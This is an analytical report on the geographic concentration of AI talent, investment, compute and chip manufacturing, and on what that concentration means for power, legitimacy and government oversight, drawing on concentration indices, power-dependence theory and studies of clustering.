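# Geographic Concentration of AI Capability: Effects on Power and Legitimacy

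## What is concentrated, and what power and legitimacy mean

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of them are close together. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and most of their serious rivals are elsewhere in the United States or in China. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have begun to ask how this geography may affect which regions grow rich, which governments can supervise the companies, how countries without an AI industry fare, and whether a few people could end up with power that nobody can take back.

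### What a frontier laboratory needs

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Each one needs researchers and engineers who know how to build large models, and few people do. It needs compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers that house them, to train and run its models. It also needs capital to pay for all this well before revenue arrives, and electricity, sometimes as much as a city uses.

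Some of these inputs move more easily than others. Money can cross a border in a day. Companies build data centers where they can quickly get land and a lot of electricity, while researchers mostly live where there are other researchers and other employers. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, said in Axios' *A massive regional gap is opening around AI* (2021) that AI depended on "a super-specific talent base" and massive computing power, and that many places had neither.

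Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a stack in which models depend on compute, compute on chips, and chips on electricity and refined minerals. The sole supplier of any layer has power over everyone who uses it.

### One data center, many places

The largest computing site built for OpenAI is in Abilene, a city in west Texas. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page by the research organization Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, puts its capacity at about a million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that the equipment draws 824 megawatts and that the capital cost is $31.2 billion. The site has gas turbines next to its halls. Epoch AI's figures are partly inferred. In September, Oracle, which supplies the site's computing power, reported that six of the eight buildings had been delivered, with 618 megawatts between them, and Epoch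 AI reckons that the last two have started up since.

Other companies own the chips and buildings OpenAI uses in Texas. Oracle bought the chips and rents out the computing power, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data center startup Crusoe own the facility. They raised $15 billion in debt and equity to build it, and the bank JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion in loans, TechSpot reported in 2025.

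Nvidia designs the chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Until recently, they could fairly be described as made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports that TSMC's plant in Arizona now also produces the silicon for this generation of Nvidia chips in volume, but that every piece still crosses the Pacific for packaging, the step that joins the processors to their memory. No American factory makes or packages that memory either. The plants meant to fill these gaps will not start production before 2028.

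| Part of the project | Company | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Research and models | OpenAI | San Francisco |
| Ownership of the chips | Oracle | Chips stand in Abilene, Texas |
| Ownership of the facility | Blue Owl Capital, Crusoe | Abilene, Texas |
| Chip design | Nvidia | Santa Clara, California |
| Processor silicon | TSMC | Taiwan, and now Arizona |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |

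### Companies, regions and countries

"AI is concentrated" can mean at least three things. Concentration in companies means that a few firms account for most of an activity, wherever they are. Concentration in regions means that the activity happens in a few metropolitan areas, however many firms share it. Concentration in countries means that it falls under a few governments. San Francisco and Abilene both have a share in OpenAI's work, but San Francisco is a headquarters region, where people run and own AI companies, and Abilene is a host region, where the data centers are.

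One of the three can be high when another is low. If ten rival laboratories shared one city, the industry would be competitive by company but extremely concentrated by region. If the industry were a single laboratory with staff spread over thirty cities, it would be concentrated by company but dispersed by region.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, economists' usual measure of concentration, can differ depending on whether it is calculated by company or by region. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, so one firm with the whole market scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Suppose two companies hold 30 percent of a market each and four others hold 10 percent each. By company, the index is 900 + 900 + 400 = 2,200. If the two large companies are in one region and each small one is in a region of its own, the same market's index by region is 3,600 + 400 = 4,000.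 As long as each company sits wholly in one region, the regional index is never lower than the company index.

Akimitsu applies this index to the whole AI stack. Usage of frontier models scores about 1,150, well under the 1,800 at which US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated. The machines that print the finest circuits score 10,000, since one company makes them all. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores close to 9,800, but that figure measures concentration among countries, while the figure for the machines measures concentration among companies. The difference matters because competition law can in principle break up a dominant firm but can do nothing about a foreign state's hold on refining. In that case, Akimitsu argues, governments fall back on export controls and subsidies for domestic industry. The low score for models may understate concentration, because it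 measures which systems people use rather than which are strongest, and several of the dozen providers share a region.

### Power, and the power of being indispensable

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests." That basis could be a law, an army, a fortune or a product that nobody can do without.

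The last of these is the least conspicuous, and the sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory on it. Emerson measures A's power over B by how much resistance from B the other could overcome, and sets it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere. A usually needs something from B too, so the side that depends less has power over the other. This power is a potential, so it exists even if A never makes a demand and B never notices the relationship.

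Emerson also insisted that "X has power" is empty unless one says over whom. For example, OpenAI may have a good deal of power over a business that has rebuilt its work around OpenAI's models, but very little over TSMC, whose packaging plants in Taiwan it cannot currently replace.

In this theory, the weaker party can restore some balance in four ways. For example, a country that relies on a foreign laboratory for the AI in its hospitals and tax offices can learn to want the service less, or develop another supplier. It can make itself more valuable to the laboratory, as a market or as a source of something scarce. Or it can join with other customers so that the laboratory can no longer play them off against each other.

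Scholars of international relations separately reached a similar idea. Akimitsu traces it from Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can turn its smaller partners' dependence on trade into political power, to Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. In 2019 they described how states with legal authority over the central points of a global network can cut rivals off from it or watch what passes through. Consistent with Emerson, Akimitsu adds that each of AI's raw materials is such a small part of the final cost that even a steep price rise barely matters, but losing the supply does harm.

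### State capacity

State capacity is a government's practical ability to learn what is happening, make rules about it and enforce them. Learning what is happening is harder than it may seem, as the Abilene data center illustrates. Epoch AI reconstructed the site's growth from satellite and drone images, company statements and regulatory filings, and used a model to estimate its power from the cooling equipment. Outsiders can therefore track the site's physical growth, but images can't show what OpenAI trains there or how OpenAI's models behave before release. To find that out, a government needs a legal right to ask and officials who understand the answer, and the AI laboratories hire from the same small pool of people.

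Location also affects what a government can do. A government with authority over the headquarters can summon the executives, and one with authority over the site can refuse a permit or cut off the electricity. A government whose citizens only use the product can do none of these, though it can still close its own market.

### Legitimacy

Power can be effective without being legitimate, or rightful. Writers use "legitimacy" in two senses that are easy to confuse.

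Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people accept that those with power are entitled to it. This is Weber's sense, and researchers can study it with surveys or by observing whether people comply. Normative legitimacy is whether those with power are in fact entitled to it, whatever people believe. A popular dictator may have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the political theorist David Beetham's intermediate position that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people under it. This requires more than their approval but less than a universal moral standard. The same entry notes that many recent writers find the concept's original focus on the state too narrow, and AI companies are a reason to agree with them.

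Legitimacy can come from people's say in decisions, through votes, consultation or consent (input legitimacy), or from good results (output legitimacy). Either kind can be perceived or actual. If customers trust a laboratory because its products help them, it has perceived output legitimacy. Whether helpful products could ever entitle a company to make decisions for everyone is a contested normative question.

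Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that performance alone cannot produce perceived legitimacy, citing social media as evidence. Platforms gave far more people a way to publish and organize, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded with an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions and publishes its reasons. In Abiri's view, imitating a court can justify how a company uses its power, but leaves open why the company should have it. Abiri warns that too little legitimacy encourages users to leave and governments to regulate. The warning about regulation looks sounder than the one about users leaving, since the big platforms still have billions of users.

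### The chain of questions

The worry about geographic concentration is really a chain of claims, each leaning on the one before:

1. Clustering. AI companies, their staff and their investors gather in a few places, and something keeps them there.
2. Unequal gains. The income and tax revenue from AI go mostly to those places, while other regions get less, or lose work.
3. Influence and dependence. Wealth gives the companies a hold over the governments that host them, and people elsewhere come to rely on systems they do not control.
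4. Weaker oversight. Governments lose the ability, or the will, to supervise the laboratories.
5. Control by a few. A very small group gains lasting control over decisions that affect everyone, without effective checks.

Each link needs its own test, because any of them can fail while the others hold. A region can grow rich without gaining much political influence, and a country can rely on foreign suppliers and still bargain well with them.

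The last link doesn't need the earlier ones either. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) requires three things for an extreme case: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Some of the routes it describes have little to do with clusters. One laboratory might pull far ahead through AI that rapidly improves itself, or somebody might hack or seize a powerful system. Geography could make such an event more likely or harder to stop, which is a narrower claim than saying it would cause one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he is uncomfortable with how suddenly and accidentally power has gathered in the industry, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

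### Where the idea came from

The first link is much older than AI. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* traces it to the English economist Alfred Marshall. His work in the 1890s on industrial districts, where many firms in one trade sit side by side, suggested that industries grow faster and more efficiently when they cluster. Later research turned to the regions that fall behind, and the economic geographer Andrés Rodríguez-Pose called their condition "development traps."

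Muro and Liu (2021), in *The geography of AI*, made an early attempt to map AI activity in the United States. They scored 384 metropolitan areas on seven measures, each adjusted for population: federal research grants, federal contracts, papers at two leading conferences, patents, AI companies, job postings and workers' listed skills. An algorithm sorted the areas into five groups by similarity. The two Bay Area metros, San Francisco and San Jose, formed their own group and had about a quarter of the papers, patents and companies. Together with 13 "early adopters", they had about two-thirds of the country's AI assets. Another 21 areas relied largely on federal research money, 87 had some activity, and the remaining 261 had almost none.

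The map predates ChatGPT, and only 3 percent of US firms had adopted AI as of 2018. None of its seven measures counts chips, data centers or electricity, so it could not have captured what makes a place like Abilene important now. The study compares regions within one country, so it doesn't show how few companies or governments are behind the activity. A follow-up from the same institution, Muro and Methkupally's *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), found that the Bay Area alone had 13 percent of AI-related job postings and that the generative AI boom was beginning to reach more cities. The 13 percent is not evidence of a decline from the earlier figure of one quarter, which counted papers, patents and companies rather than job postings.

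## Where AI talent, money and computing power are

Published estimates of the San Francisco Bay Area's share of AI range from 13 percent (Brookings' figure for AI-related job postings) to 91 percent. Most of them are compatible because they measure different things as shares of different totals, and because OpenAI and Anthropic are so large that a result can depend heavily on whether the dataset includes them.

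### What the companies are worth

The highest figure comes from *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, by the technology investor Elad Gil. It covers unicorns, private companies worth more than $1 billion, at their values on December 31, 2025. Of these, 97 earned most of their revenue from generative AI. The Bay Area had 91 percent of their combined value, and no other city had more than 2 percent.

Gil's figures cover only private companies, so they leave out Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. They must also leave out ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, which develops its own AI models. Gil values it at $300 billion, far more than 2 percent of the total. It is presumably excluded because it earns most of its money in other ways. Gil also warns that new funding rounds reach the underlying data late.

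Much of the 91 percent comes from two companies. Gil tracked 48 generative-AI companies that were unicorns throughout 2025, and together they gained $778 billion in value. OpenAI gained about $343 billion and Anthropic about $334 billion:

(343 + 334) / 778 = 677 / 778 ≈ 87 percent

The other 46 companies shared about $101 billion, or $2.2 billion each.

Gil's numbers also allow a rough estimate of the Bay Area's share without OpenAI and Anthropic. Generative-AI companies made up 22 percent of a unicorn total of about $5.8 trillion, or roughly $1,280 billion, of which the Bay Area had about $1,160 billion. OpenAI was worth $500 billion, and Anthropic was worth at least the $334 billion it had just gained. Without them, the Bay Area has about $330 billion out of $440 billion, or around three-quarters, so the two firms account for only part of the region's lead. With both firms included, the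 market scores about 2,200 or a little more on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index by company, and at least 8,281 (91 squared) by region.

These values are nearly a year old, and the companies have grown quickly since. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Stock listings would instead lower the Bay Area's measured share, because a company that goes public stops being a unicorn. If both laboratories listed their shares, the Bay Area's 91 percent would drop to about three-quarters, even if no company moved.

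### Where investors put their money

The 60 percent figure is the Bay Area's share of the money that AI companies worldwide raised in 2025. It comes from the startup database Crunchbase and the conference organizer HumanX. HumanX's *AI Investment Doubles to $211B* (2026) gives the amounts: $126 billion out of $211 billion. The same report put the Bay Area's share of the number of deals at only 22 percent, as TechBriefly noted. The average Bay Area deal was therefore more than five times the size of the average deal elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $58.5 billion of the money. Without them, the Bay Area's share falls to 44 percent:

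(126 − 58.5) / (211 − 58.5) = 67.5 / 152.5 ≈ 44 percent

The 51.5 percent figure comes from Carta, which makes software that startups use to track who owns their shares. SaaStr, a site for software founders, reported it from Carta's ranking of American metropolitan areas for July 2025 to June 2026. The figure for calendar year 2025 was 53.4 percent, according to Carta's own article, *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* (Dowd, 2026).

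Carta's figure should be higher than Crunchbase's, because it is a share of American funding rather than the world's. US companies raised $166 billion of Crunchbase's total, which puts the Bay Area's share of American AI funding at 76 percent, compared with 53 percent in Carta's data. Carta's share is lower mainly because its data miss the largest rounds. Bay Area startups on Carta, in all industries, raised $39.92 billion in 2025. *What’s Fueling California’s Record Run For Startup Funding?*, Crunchbase reporting reposted by CryptoRank, says OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round that year. Dealroom, a third database, puts the total for all Bay Area startups at $154 billion (Walker, 2026, *Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone*). Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the Bay Area's share of Crunchbase's American total falls from 76 to 63 percent, so the two laboratories account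 for more than half of the gap with Carta.

| Bay Area share | Share of what | Period | Main gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | Value of private generative-AI companies worth over $1 billion, worldwide | End of 2025 | Listed companies | Gil |
| About 60% | Money raised by AI companies worldwide | 2025 | What listed companies spend on their own AI | HumanX |
| 53.4% | Money raised by US AI startups on Carta | 2025 | The largest rounds | Dowd |
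| 51.5% | Money raised by US AI startups on Carta | July 2025 to June 2026 | The largest rounds | SaaStr |
| 22% | Number of AI deals worldwide | 2025 | The size of each deal | TechBriefly |

Carta's number is probably the better guide to where an ordinary AI startup raises money, and Crunchbase's to where most of the money goes. It isn't clear from the Carta data that concentration is increasing for AI, though SaaStr reads the data as a sign that concentration is increasing in general. The Bay Area's share was 51 percent in the twelve months that *There Is No Next Silicon Valley Bay Area Stands Alone* (Walker, 2025) covers, 53.4 percent in 2025, and 51.5 percent in the latest period, and these periods overlap.

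The evidence of growing geographic concentration is better for seed funding, though the figures cover all industries. Bay Area startups received 45 percent of American seed funding in 2025, up from 28 percent in 2023, according to Crunchbase data that CryptoRank reposted. Two-thirds of seed-stage startups were still based elsewhere.

Funding has since become more concentrated in a few companies. In the first quarter of 2026, AI startups raised $242 billion, more than in all of 2025, and four companies received $188 billion of all venture funding, according to Digital Applied's *AI Venture Funding 2026* (2026), which cites Crunchbase.

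AI companies in the United States receive far more venture capital than those in any other country. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) counts $258.7 billion of venture investment in AI, using a different database and a broader set of firms than Crunchbase. American firms received 75 percent of it, EU firms 6 percent, and Chinese and British firms 5 percent each. The investors are more spread out, with Americans supplying about 56 percent of the money, British investors 9 percent, Chinese investors 8 percent and EU investors 7 percent. The two sets of percentages are shares of different totals, since the dollar amounts for investors imply a total nearer $220 billion. Even so, a good part of the money invested in American AI companies seems to come from abroad, and foreign investors would receive some of any eventual profit.

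### Revenue and profits

Revenue is easier to assign to a country than profit. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. By this measure the gap between countries is wide, and the two San Francisco companies again account for most of it.

But the laboratories spend much of their revenue on compute. Media reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud computing at $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI's suppliers include Microsoft and Oracle, while Anthropic pays mainly Amazon and Google. Microsoft and Amazon are based in the Seattle area, so money that customers pay a San Francisco laboratory may become income for a company in Washington state. Epoch AI reports that the cloud companies put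 most of their operating profits into new data centers and chips. A map of today's profits would therefore look different from a map of valuations, which reflect what investors expect the companies to earn later.

### Skilled workers

The evidence on talent is weaker than the evidence on money. Brookings' 13 percent figure is a share of AI-related job postings, a broad category in which a bank's posting for an AI engineer counts as much as a frontier laboratory's.

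The figure also leaves out much of the small group who know how to build the largest models. Companies may recruit these people without posting a job. When Meta decided in 2025 to catch up in frontier AI, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to top researchers and offered them enormous pay, according to Epoch AI.

Commentators often infer where AI talent is from where the capital is. SaaStr concludes from Carta's data that AI talent has not left the Bay Area, and Gil says the region has an "effective monopoly on top AI companies and talent". Both datasets locate companies by their headquarters and don't record where staff work. The inference is plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic but much less reliable for the many startups that hire remotely. Job postings suggest that ordinary AI work is far more dispersed than AI wealth.

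### Compute by location

Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a neighboring site for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1's chips would count toward Memphis if compute were measured by location, SpaceX if by owner, and Anthropic if by user.

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. The dataset is incomplete. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

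Epoch AI has since tried a different method. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records can be used to trace them to the importing countries. Adding China's own production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. It updated the database on November 12. In the first half of 2026 alone, the American share was 78 percent, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models. Because the methods differ, the 72 percent figure does not mean that the American share has fallen from three-quarters.

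Researchers know much less about which cities and counties the chips are in. In July 2026, Epoch AI's list of large AI data centers, in operation or under construction, had more than 60 sites, three of them in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Together they accounted for about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, so the list doesn't show where most of it is. The sites that Epoch AI describes for the leading American laboratories are mostly far from San Francisco, in places such as Abilene, Memphis and Indiana. Chinese sites are smaller. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

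The gap between where computing power is located and who controls it may widen. The largest project in Epoch AI's 2025 cluster data was a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 planned to build it and to operate it with several American companies. If the campus opens as planned, the United Arab Emirates will host a larger share of computing power, but American firms may use much of the campus's capacity.

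### Compute by owner and by user

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 25 percent, the equivalent of five million H100s, most of it in chips of its own design. Google and Meta, both Bay Area companies, together owned about a third of the total.

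Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines ownership loosely. It credits rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which dominate the valuation figures, barely appear. It also ignores outside investors who may own part of a data center.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total, compared with the 10 percent from customs data. Smuggling could explain much of the gap, because the ownership estimate excludes chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that these chips amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the million or so that Chinese companies bought openly gives China about 1.7 million of roughly 20 million worldwide, or 8.5 percent. Neither estimate includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

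Users are the hardest group to measure, and Epoch AI calls its estimates here more tentative than its usual work. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world total depends on how long new chips take to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and if it is six months, about 12 million:

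1.7 / 16 ≈ 11 percent; 1.7 / 12 ≈ 14 percent

Epoch AI rounds this to between 10 and 15 percent. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent, and that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

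The two laboratories' share of the world's compute is growing, however. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's tripled each year. If the two laboratories started with a combined 20 percent and kept up OpenAI's pace, they would have about 40 percent in two and a half years and 80 percent in five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and notes that the laboratories could not keep growing so fast once they used most of the world's supply, unless chip production sped up a great deal.

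### Who makes the chips

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated by country than computing power. Taiwan, through TSMC, had about 90 percent of leading-edge AI chip fabrication in 2025, followed by South Korea with 6 percent, the United States with 3 percent and China with 1 percent, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* by WireScreen, a company that sells information on Chinese companies. These figures are rounded estimates, and they count TSMC's share as Taiwan's. Because TSMC also has a plant in Arizona, Taiwan's share can fall while TSMC's stays the same.

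Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's share of graphics processors suggests. WireScreen gives Nvidia about 92 percent of discrete graphics processors, but that category leaves out TPUs, the custom chips that provide most of Google's computing power. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's amount, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. More competition among designers has not made manufacturing less concentrated, because TSMC makes TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips.

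China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which designs its own AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

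## Why AI work gathers in a few places

OpenAI and Anthropic remain in San Francisco even though it is one of the most expensive cities in the United States and most of the chips they depend on are far away. Economists explain such choices by agglomeration economies, the productivity gains that firms and workers get from being near others in their field. These gains are hard to measure because talented people move to successful places and might have done just as well elsewhere. In 2026 the best-known estimate of the gains for inventors turned out to contain serious errors, and newer work suggests that part of the advantage comes from large companies rather than from places.

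### Sharing, matching and learning

Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga, two economists who study cities, divide the gains by how they arise: through sharing, matching or learning.

Firms that are close together can share suppliers that none of them could keep busy alone. A lawyer who specializes in contracts for computing power needs several clients who buy it, and an investor who can tell a good training plan from a bad one needs a steady supply of founders. About 60 percent of the money that AI companies raised in 2025 went to companies in the Bay Area, so anyone who invests in AI has good reason to keep an office there.

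Matching workers to jobs is easier where employers cluster. An engineer who knows how to keep a training run going on 100,000 chips has few possible employers. If a city has only one of them, specializing is risky, because losing the job would mean moving away. In a city with five, the risk is small, and each employer can fill such a post in weeks.

Learning is the gain Alfred Marshall made famous in 1890, when he wrote that in an industrial district the mysteries of the trade are "as it were in the air." People pick up methods from neighbors, former colleagues and friends at other companies, often before anyone has written them down.

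Sharing and matching could keep a cluster together even if nobody learned anything from people at other companies. Most studies of inventors can't separate the effects of sharing, matching and learning, because their data cover only the resulting patents.

### How a small lead grows

If two towns start out alike and one happens to get a few more AI startups, engineers who want a choice of employers move there. New founders go where the engineers are, investors follow the founders, and each arrival makes the town slightly more attractive to the next. Paul Krugman built this feedback into a formal model in 1991. Crowding slows the growth, because land, housing and commuting cost more as a town fills up. Growth stops when these higher costs cancel the benefit of being there.

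A place can gain its initial lead by accident. Moretti (2019), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, recounts that Microsoft began in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where its main clients were, and moved to Seattle in 1979 because its founders, Bill Gates and Paul Allen, wanted to be near their families. Albuquerque had the more developed software sector at the time, but Seattle is now one of the largest software clusters in the country.

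Housing costs probably constrain frontier laboratories less than they constrain other firms, because the laboratories can pay their researchers enough to cover almost any rent. An ordinary startup can't, which may partly explain why two-thirds of American seed-stage startups are outside the Bay Area even though most of the money is there.

### Moretti's measurement

Moretti followed 109,846 American inventors, the top tenth by number of patents from 1971 to 2007, using every US patent filed in those years and later granted. He defines a cluster as one research field in one of 179 city regions, and measures its size as the number of other inventors there as a share of the field. In 2007, ten city regions had 69.3 percent of the inventors in computer science, and the Bay Area alone had 26.1 percent.

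A plain comparison of large and small clusters would credit the place with the talent of the people it attracts. Moretti therefore compared each inventor with the same person in other years, when the cluster around them was larger or smaller, and allowed for differences between companies and for good and bad years in each city. The result, in the main table of the published article, is an elasticity of 0.0676. A cluster that is 10 percent larger goes with about 0.67 percent more patents per inventor per year. With S for cluster size:

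productivity ∝ S^0.0676

Productivity scales with cluster size to the power of 0.0676, so doubling a cluster raises productivity by 4.8 percent (2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048) and a tenfold increase raises it by 17 percent (10^0.0676 ≈ 1.17). In 2007 the Bay Area had about 867 times as many computer-science inventors as Gainesville, Florida, the median cluster. Taken literally, the formula implies that the same person would be 58 percent more productive in the Bay Area than in Gainesville.

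These numbers also give a rough idea of how strong Krugman's brake has to be. If pay followed productivity, an engineer earning $200,000 would earn about $234,000 in a cluster ten times the size. Extra housing costs of about $2,800 a month would cancel the gain.

Kodak's decline provided a natural experiment. In 1996 the company employed 49 percent of the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital photography then destroyed the demand for film, the number of Kodak inventors in the city fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007, and Rochester's cluster of inventors roughly halved. Moretti studied the city's other inventors, excluding everyone who worked on photography. Among people who patented in both 1996 and 2007, the output of those who started in Rochester fell by about a fifth relative to that of inventors elsewhere. A cruder comparison of whoever was patenting in each year showed a loss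 of about 6 percent.

By the formula, halving a cluster should lower inventors' productivity by only about 4.6 percent. The larger Rochester figure is more than four times that. Inventors with long careers may depend on their neighbors more than others do, or something besides cluster size may have hurt Rochester. Xerox, another large local employer, was also in trouble, but Moretti got a similar result when he repeated the cruder comparison without Xerox's inventors.

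Moretti ran two further tests of whether larger clusters cause higher productivity. In the first, Moretti reports that inventors who moved to a larger cluster patented more from the year of the move and showed no improvement beforehand, which counts against the idea that companies in big clusters simply hire people who were already improving. The second test used firms with offices in several cities. Microsoft, for example, had three computer-science inventors in Boston in 1996. If Microsoft was growing everywhere else, its Boston office would probably grow too, for reasons unrelated to Boston. Moretti checked whether inventors at other Boston companies then became more productive.

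Finally, Moretti estimated what the country would lose if the inventors in each field lived in equal numbers in every city. Two imaginary clusters show why there is a loss at all. With 90 inventors in one and 10 in the other, total output is

90 × 90^0.0676 + 10 × 10^0.0676 ≈ 133.7

and with 50 in each it is

100 × 50^0.0676 ≈ 130.3

or about 2.5 percent less. The ten people in the small cluster gain a good deal, but the ninety in the large one each lose a little, and there are more of them. Real clusters are far more unequal. Moretti put the national loss at 11.20 percent of patents, and at 13.34 percent in computer science. Computer scientists in the Bay Area would produce 22.76 percent less each, while those in Memphis would produce 23.36 percent more. Going only halfway to equality would cost about 2.5 percent, a much lower price for anyone who wants to spread the industry out. All of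 this assumes that nothing else changes, including the cost of housing.

### What the corrections changed

In July 2026, the American Economic Review published a comment by Wiebe (2026) on Moretti's article, which had appeared in the same journal in 2021. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organization, had hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's study because the study was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the organization's funding for housing policy. Wiebe found that both further tests fail.

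Moretti's timing test did not use the change in cluster size when an inventor moved. When Wiebe rebuilt the test to use it, moving to a larger cluster had no measurable effect on patenting. In the test with multi-city firms, the code had not sorted the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figures from another's. With the error fixed, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The null results don't prove that place is irrelevant, because, as Wiebe notes, the data may record some moves wrongly, which would make a real effect harder to detect. But without the two tests, the elasticity of 0.0676 is a correlation that may not be causal. The Rochester comparison is the best causal evidence left in the study. Wiebe's post about the comment, *Moretti replication published in AER*, lists ten problems, and none is about Rochester, although that comparison uses the same underlying data.

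One of Wiebe's smaller corrections lowers the estimated benefit of clustering, and another raises it. The article gives the elasticity as 0.0676 in one place and 0.0662 in another because its code matched patents to companies partly at random, so each run produced a slightly different dataset. On a stable dataset, the elasticity is 0.0588. It also rises with cluster size, from about 0.02 in the smallest quarter of clusters to 0.14 in the largest. If those figures were causal, spreading top inventors evenly would reduce their patents by 24 percent, compared with 9 percent if one elasticity applied everywhere.

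However, Wiebe found that patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each, possibly because companies there file more patents to use in lawsuits. Among the nine-tenths of inventors whom Moretti left out, larger clusters are associated with slightly fewer patents per person, with an elasticity of −0.035. After weighting patents by citations and including all inventors, Wiebe estimates that spreading inventors evenly would reduce patenting by 12 percent, close to Moretti's original figure. This estimate holds only if the relationship between cluster size and patenting is causal. Wiebe advises readers, "don't update too much on this paper."

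Even without flaws, Moretti's study would apply only loosely to AI. Frontier laboratories keep much of what they know secret instead of patenting it, and the study's data stop in 2007, before modern AI. The result for top inventors may apply better to AI than to most industries, since the laboratories compete for a small group of top researchers.

Studies of scientists give less support to the idea that people learn from those who work near them. Moretti cites Fabian Waldinger, who studied the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities and found that those who remained did not become less productive after losing eminent colleagues. Moretti also cites Pierre Azoulay and coauthors, who found that collaborators of star scientists published less after the stars died, but that closeness of topic mattered more than closeness of location.

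### Place or company

Moretti's clusters include inventors who work for the same employer, so an inventor who seems to gain from being in a big city may instead be gaining from working for a big company there.

*Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities* (Jin, Kermani and colleagues, 2026) counted inventors at a person's company separately from inventors outside it. The study linked the job histories of more than 500,000 inventors to their patents, so it also captured years in which a person patented nothing. With 10 percent more inventors at the same company, a person's citation-weighted patents rose by 2.2 percent.

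Jin and colleagues found that the link between a person's output and the number of inventors at other companies in the same city shrank as they controlled for more factors. Comparing different people, they found that 10 percent more outside inventors went with about 3 percent more output. The figure was about 1.3 percent when they followed the same person over time. When they also controlled for lasting differences between companies, it fell slightly below zero and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that clusters look productive largely because productive companies and people choose to be there.

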